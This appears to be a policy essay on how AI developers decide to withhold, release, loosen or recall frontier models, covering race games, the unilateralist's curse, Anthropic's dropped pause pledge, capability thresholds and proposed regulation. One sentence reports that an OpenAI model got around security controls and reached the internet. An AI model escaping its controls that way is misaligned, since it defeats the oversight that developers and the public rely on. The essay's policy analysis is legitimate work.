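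The 27% is calculated from an illustrative scenario, so it is not a forecast. After one of *N* laboratories makes a small cut, the others slow down only if the prize for commercial leadership is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory keeps without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The threshold is three times for three laboratories and eight times for four.

Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace that is best for them collectively, because none could get ahead. Open-weight releases are far from this ideal because they come late, companies keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever is published.

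In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing with an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. They took the opponent's last choice into account, and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. This suggests that a leader's caution may be the most useful kind, since it sets an example and leaves others less far behind. But companies may respond differently, because the participants didn't have investors or years of work at stake.

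### The most optimistic developer

Developers can release too much even if none of them cares about profit. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take an action that affects the rest. In one example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and cools the planet anyway.

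In the mathematical version, the action has a true value *V*, and each member's estimate of it contains a random error. Members act if their own estimate is positive. Let *p* be the probability that one member wrongly thinks a harmful action is worthwhile. The probability that at least one of *N* members does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50% with four members and 82% with ten. The member with the most favourable error always decides the outcome, so this can happen even if nobody is biased or selfish.

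This describes open weights well, since a single publication gives everyone the capability. With more developers, misses become more common and false alarms rarer, at least for the public as a whole. If *V* is +1, a single developer wrongly withholds the model 16% of the time, but the chance that five independent developers all withhold it is about one in 10,000. So as the number of developers grows, the public has less need for any one of them to be bold and more need for each to be careful about irreversible mistakes.

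Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which members of a group should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, defer to the group, or each draw conclusions from the others' restraint. A developer about to publish something that four rivals have withheld should ask what it would believe if it knew that all four had judged the risk too high. In one worked case, a lone decider should act on any estimate of the action's value above zero. With two deciders, the estimate should be above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

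These figures probably overstate the problem. Developers use similar tests and hire from the same universities, so they tend to make the same errors. If five developers all make the same mistake, a release is no more likely than it would be with one developer. A developer can also partly reverse a hosted release. The value of a release also depends on who makes it, because one company's safeguards may be much better than another's.

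The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* remarks that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. A norm of conformity could help established companies discourage newcomers. But Bostrom and colleagues apply the principle equally to anyone who can block a joint effort, such as a country with a veto at the United Nations. A developer that refuses to join an otherwise unanimous agreement to wait is in that position, so under the same principle it should reconsider.

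The unilateralist's curse is also a reason to be wary of the argument that someone else will release a capability anyway. That may be true, but if every developer reasons this way, the capability gets released even when most of them privately think it shouldn't be.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic once made a promise that resembled the irrevocable commitment in the race model. In September 2023, it introduced its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

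On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when development outran its safety measures, Firstpost reported. The company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful companies stopped and others carried on, it wrote in a blog post, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company had hoped that the industry would come to agree on the risks, but it had not. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently voiced similar doubts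 about any one company slowing down without help from regulators.

A fixed promise can also be a bad guide to safety. The conditions for pausing that a company set in 2023 may, three years later, require it to hold back a model that poses little danger and allow it to release one that is very dangerous.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise with a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. It also separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what the company will do itself. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "giving up on hard commitments and barriers to releasing models". He thinks it will now release a model whenever its own arguments seem reasonable to it. But he credits Anthropic for saying so openly, which he thinks is better than quietly breaking the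 promise later.

Whether Anthropic was right to drop its promise to wait even if its rivals didn't depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma that developers play once, such a promise only loses the company customers, so Anthropic was right to drop it. If releasing alone is worth only 2.5, a dependable promise is useful because it can bring a rival's *y* above two-thirds. But the promise doesn't have to be unconditional. "We will hold back as long as our rivals do" would reassure a cautious rival just as well, with much less risk of being the only one to wait. This conditional promise would not help with a capability so dangerous that a company should withhold it whatever its rivals do.

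Six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although its policy no longer required it to. But rivals can rely on a promise in advance, while they learn of a voluntary decision only when the company announces it.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei argues that Anthropic can influence its rivals through a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and then uses ordinary competition to spread it. He tells people who accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Published safety research can spread directly, and detailed public reports help society oversee the industry.

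He acknowledges that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz's main criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) is that Anthropic sets an example in safety and in speed, and rivals can copy both. If its safety standard is still far too low, as he believes, that is a bad trade-off. He likes the hiring mechanism but suspects it can mislead, because applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about.

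The evidence that rivals follow a cautious developer is stronger for inspection and reporting than for waiting. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Later that month, six companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

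It isn't clear how much of this Anthropic caused, since a serious security incident in July had given every company a reason to accept more scrutiny. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the two-developer game. An auditor costs a company little compared with its revenue, so a small reward from job applicants or customers can make up for it. Holding back a model for months costs far more. Amodei makes this distinction in the September essay, where Anthropic adopts the evaluators on its own but treats limits on the pace of progress as something companies must agree on together.

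### Chatbots held back in 2022

Two developers had chatbots they could have offered to the public before ChatGPT existed. Google demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, but let outsiders use it only in limited trials. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on March 14, 2023, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to its first users a week later. Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. In the game's terms, ChatGPT's release had cut the value of waiting from 3 to 1, and both cautious companies released their chatbots within four months of it.

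Anthropic's and Google's restraint did not spread to OpenAI, but this is a weak test of the race to the top. Anthropic was small and did not campaign publicly about holding Claude back, so few people saw its restraint, and applicants and customers had little to reward. Google's caution was more widely known, but Google also had a profitable search business and a reputation for accuracy to protect, so it was a poor example of sacrifice for safety.

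By holding Claude back after it was ready, Anthropic may still have delayed the commercial race that followed ChatGPT by about half a year, though people disagree about whether an earlier race would have been harmful. One developer's willingness to release was enough to end the caution of two others, but the episode doesn't demonstrate the unilateralist's curse, because we don't know that releasing ChatGPT was a mistake.

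### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic's most visible restraint so far came four years later. On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it improved its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, which partly answers the complaint that companies withhold models from the public while using them freely themselves.

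The same essay announced that the company would separately delay training its next model by at least six weeks. News reports tended to treat the two decisions as one, although pausing release keeps finished models from the public and delaying training postpones a model that does not exist yet.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If shareholders reliably reacted this way, waiting would have a higher payoff than it does in the game. But one opening price is weak evidence. The company had been public for only eleven days, and buyers might have been responding to rumours over the weekend that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

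Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded within hours of Anthropic's announcement by calling for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. This is some support for the race to the top, because a rival publicly took up the same cause, but calling for standards is a much weaker step than pausing its own releases. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, two months before Anthropic's announcement, but it did so after one of its own models had got around security controls and reached the internet, which gave it a separate reason for caution.

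Pressure from staff and critics may have influenced Anthropic more than Anthropic's example influenced other developers. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei described the training delay as proactive. Whether or not it was, the hiring mechanism he describes can also put pressure on the company that is supposed to set the example.

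The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much time measures like these would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the results as medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in training one model | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
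| 60 to 90 day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

The training delay gains so little because the company's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The estimate for the 60 to 90 day wait is generous because it is based on a wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in an AI model. Anthropic is trying only the 14-day version, and the longer one is part of the legislation Amodei has proposed.

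Lifland regards even the longer wait as too short. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. This resembles the conditional strategy in the repeated game, with an initial sacrifice to make the offer believable. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

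All these projections estimate how much later a capability would be developed, whereas a release pause affects how much later people outside the company could use it. A developer could withhold every new model for a year without slowing its own research. The time gained by Anthropic's release pause depends on how soon a rival offers an adequate substitute.

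## What rule should govern restricting, loosening and recall?

A developer that decides everything in launch week is likely to repeat the mistakes already described. Rules written in advance reduce that discretion.

### Thresholds, and rivals that ignore them

A capability threshold ties stronger safeguards to something a model can do. One threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

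A threshold makes it harder for a company to decide, as the launch date approaches, that a dangerous ability is acceptable. But it doesn't help with dangers that nobody listed, such as the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also concedes that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. And *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that two equally capable models may call for different decisions if attackers can replace one more easily than the other.

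Some thresholds can change in response to rivals. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

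This clause prevents a developer from keeping a restriction that no longer delays anybody, but its weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether the rival's system is equivalent. The clause should apply only to the ability the rival has matched. GLM-5.3, for example, might have justified looser limits on finding known flaws, where it equalled Mythos 5, but not on building attacks, where it didn't. The clause also shouldn't cover faults in the developer's own model, since a rival's release of a deceptive model doesn't justify releasing another.

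Anthropic's current policy works the other way round. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry and commits to aim for them itself where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If nobody can tell what rivals are doing, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place because it can't confirm that the risks have changed, while Anthropic's extra commitments don't take effect because it can't be confident that others have matched them. This makes little difference for known chemical and biological weapons, since Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry anyway. For novel ones, it promises protections at least as strong as those it already has, while recommending that the industry be able to stop even well-resourced attackers.

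Anthropic's earlier policy, from October 2024, had a footnote closer to OpenAI's clause. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the footnote, which covered the case of a rival passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Opening weights in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness should depend on how safe it has been shown to be, with more capable models opened in tiers. A developer might publish a small version first, then let outside researchers study the full one. Because publishing the full weights can't be reversed, the developer would do so only after the most demanding test, in which its own experts try to make the model dangerous by retraining it, as OpenAI's experts did with gpt-oss.

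The middle tier is less secure than it looks if researchers receive the model's weights. Suppose 200 vetted groups each have a 0.5% chance of leaking their copy or having it stolen. The chance that at least one copy gets out is 63%. The developer can avoid most of this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting researchers work there.

Tiers don't stop a less careful company from publishing. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when weights are safe to release, so each developer would set its own tiers. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is a step towards a common standard. It encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, because they can't easily monitor use afterwards.

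### Dates and conditions for loosening

A review date mostly protects small groups of users, such as virologists. The developer announces when it will review the restriction, what evidence it will consider, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. That default will often decide whether the restriction stays. For a hosted model, the restriction should probably lapse, because the developer can reimpose it, but it should stay for open weights.

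The developer must be able to check the conditions for loosening while the restriction is still in force, so a measured miss rate is a better condition than "no known misuse". If a classifier catches all of about 300 new dangerous virology requests in a test, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such requests. The developer could publish that result alongside the fall in false alarms, which Anthropic did not do when it loosened Fable 5's biology restrictions. Attackers will invent methods that were not in the test, so testing has to continue after the restriction ends.

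Some events should bring the review forward. Daniel Commey's list in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* includes new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users are removing safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised fixes. Costs already vary widely between models. Commey cites AISI's estimates that a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 at advertised prices with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was the weakest of these at such attacks.

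Setting a review date doesn't stop a company from loosening restrictions too soon, because the company can choose an early date and easy conditions. An outsider should therefore be able to see both in advance.

### Recall plans

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to developing internal safety procedures for incidents. If it couldn't put required safeguards in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. Anthropic (2026) also describes a non-binding plan from October 2024 for responding to a new way of bypassing its safeguards. The company would retrain and test its classifiers, change the model's instructions if it couldn't fix the weakness at once, and pass difficult cases to human reviewers.

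Those are mostly plans for repair. A recall plan would also specify who can switch the model off, what evidence is enough to justify doing so, which older model takes over, and which customers, such as hospitals, need a warning.

Such a plan mainly raises *d*, the chance that the developer acts in time. Suppose 80% of the later harm depends on the developer's servers. With a 50% chance of acting in time, a recall prevents 40% of the later harm on average. If preparation raises that chance to 90%, a recall prevents 72%, which is above the two-thirds that made immediate release the better choice in the two-period example. A tested fallback also makes a recall less disruptive. Such a plan is almost useless for published weights.

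### Commey's review

A developer could follow all these rules and still not know whether its restriction was helping. Commey, who used a formal model to compare four release policies, proposes a review to find out.

The reviewer first chooses a time horizon, names the groups that a restriction would affect and lists the ways each group could get a substitute. The reviewer then estimates how likely each group is to have the capability by the end of that period, with and without a release. The reviewer also considers how well each group could use the capability to attack or protect, and which protections defenders will have deployed by what date. A memorandum records the evidence for each estimate and the events that would reopen the decision.

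No single organisation has all this evidence. The developer can test how its model behaves after malicious retraining, and cloud companies can count how often their safeguards refuse legitimate incident responders. Software maintainers know how long a tested fix takes to reach users. Commey warns that a laboratory's ranking of its options is a poor guide to what is best for society, which is a reason to have an outsider check the result.

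### The review applied to one model

Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in the routers that hospitals and small businesses use, and can build working attacks on them. Its developer wants to know what a restriction would achieve over six months. The numbers in this example are invented.

Skilled attackers could wait for a rival's open model, which would take six months on average, or get access through theft or intermediaries, which would take a year. If the chance of success is the same every month, the average wait for whichever comes first is four months, and 78% of skilled attackers will have a substitute within six months. Outside defenders, such as hospital IT staff, need a year on average, so only 39% of them will have one within six months. Almost no opportunists will.

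Next, the reviewer estimates what a release would add. Suppose there are 1,000 skilled attackers, 1,000 outside defenders and 10,000 opportunists. If the developer hosts the model, its misuse classifier stops 90% of the skilled attackers and 99% of the opportunists, but it blocks 30% of the defenders. If the developer publishes the weights, skilled attackers and defenders can remove the safeguards, while 60% of opportunists don't bother to remove them.

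| Group | Still without a substitute after six months | Gain the capability from a hosted release | Gain it from open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 223 | 22 | 223 |
| Outside defenders | 607 | 425 | 607 |
| Opportunists | About 10,000 | 100 | 4,000 |

Suppose an opportunist does 1% as much harm as a skilled attacker. A hosted release then adds the equivalent of 23 skilled attackers and helps 425 defenders. The release is worthwhile if the average defender prevents more than about a twentieth of the harm a skilled attacker does. Publishing the weights instead would help another 182 defenders but add the equivalent of 240 more skilled attackers. For that to be worthwhile, the average defender would have to prevent more than about 1.3 times the harm a skilled attacker does. That figure doesn't count the loss of any chance to recall the model.

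The reviewer then looks at protection. The developer gives the router manufacturers early access, and they need three months on average to get a fix onto customers' devices. By Commey's formula, the manufacturers have a 47% chance of finishing before attackers find a substitute if the window lasts three months, and a 55% chance if it lasts six. If the developer's engineers could help halve the time for a fix, the chance with a three-month window would be 68%.

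The developer could reasonably open the hosted version to the public at once with the classifier on, give vetted defenders fuller access, and review the classifier after three months. It might promise to loosen the limits once 80% of routers had the fix, and to tighten them again if attackers got through more often than expected. It should also have a way to help defenders if the classifier refuses them in an emergency. Commey suggests a special mode for identified responders, with single-case authorisation, secure logs and later review.

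The developer would publish open weights only after the routers had the fix and its own experts had tested what malicious retraining could add. If a rival published equally capable and equally usable weights in the second month, the opportunists in the last row would gain little from another copy, and most of the case for withholding would disappear. The developer should then hold a new review immediately rather than on the planned date.

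### Who can bind every developer?

These rules bind only the developer that adopts them. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the voluntary White House accord covers six American companies but none of the Chinese companies that publish leading open-weight models.

The European Union has a stronger formal power. Article 93 of its AI Act allows the European Commission, where necessary and appropriate, to request that a company restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. They extend to foreign companies that offer models in the EU. But the Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, and a recall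 can't reach downloaded copies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state no comparable power. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, so it can hold a company to thresholds that would otherwise be voluntary. The company still writes the thresholds and can change them if it publishes its reasons. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit this law and the EU's Code of Practice.

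New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The legislature first passed a version that barred developers from deploying a model if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes both states' laws as transparency legislation.

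Federal testing before release is voluntary. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under the June executive order, developers can give the government access to a model 30 days before its planned release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes this as a continuation of the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. The export-control order against Anthropic, also issued in June, was compulsory, but it used a power designed for other purposes.

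Amodei's June proposal, modelled on aviation safety, would require a qualified third party to test models above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if the assessment showed unacceptable risk in any of them. In November, Amodei extended the idea to training and internal use.

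OpenAI published a rival framework on June 2, which Khan (2026) reviews provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The framework would require evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block a model, and the developer could go ahead after a deadline. This limits the delay a false alarm can cause, but does little to stop a developer who disagrees with the evaluator from releasing a dangerous model. Congress would have to choose between approaches like these, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January.

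Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and doesn't think compliance should protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. Lawsuits make a developer pay for more of the harm it causes, which weakens its motive to loosen restrictions too early, but a company can't fully pay for a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets.

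A federal power to block releases would remove much of the competition objection among American companies, because a developer that waited would know its domestic rivals had to meet the same standard. Competition from foreign open-weight models would remain. Commey observes that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a company from publishing weights it has already trained. China's rules for public AI services give its government no power to recall copies held abroad. The White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes, but the hotline would not give the two countries a shared rule on release.

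### Objections to a power to block

A government with the power to block dangerous models can also use it for bad reasons. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* calls the June action "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious". The forum post *White House will ad hoc decide who can individually access* similarly objects to officials choosing which organisations could use a model. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the United States had no clear answer on who should decide, what evidence should trigger intervention or how the public would know the decision was justified.

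Amodei's answer is to limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. The November proposal, as quoted by Lifland, would have decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process". Such a process takes time, which is acceptable before a developer publishes weights but awkward when a hosted model is already doing harm. A reasonable compromise would let officials suspend a hosted model at once, but only for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks. The order would then lapse unless officials had published their evidence and an independent body had upheld the order. American courts might still object to requiring permission to publish weights if they treat publication as protected speech.

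Critics also suspect that the largest companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Axios expected Amodei's June proposal to bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when he proposed slowing it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

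The concern is reasonable because testing has a large fixed cost. A $10 million assessment would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $50 million. A high computing threshold would exempt most small developers. Regulatory capture could also make the rules too weak. Amodei would allow authorised private organisations to do the testing, and if developers could choose among them, the most lenient might get the most work. The government could prevent this by assigning testers to developers.

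Weak measurement is harder to fix. Lifland thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He still supports a power to block, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks in the public interest.

Suppose five of 100 new models are dangerous. If a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones, a government that blocks every flagged model will block four dangerous models and 19 safe ones. This is still worthwhile if allowing a dangerous model is more than 4.75 times as bad as blocking a safe one. But since 19 of the 23 blocked models would be safe, developers need a quick way to challenge the result with better evidence.
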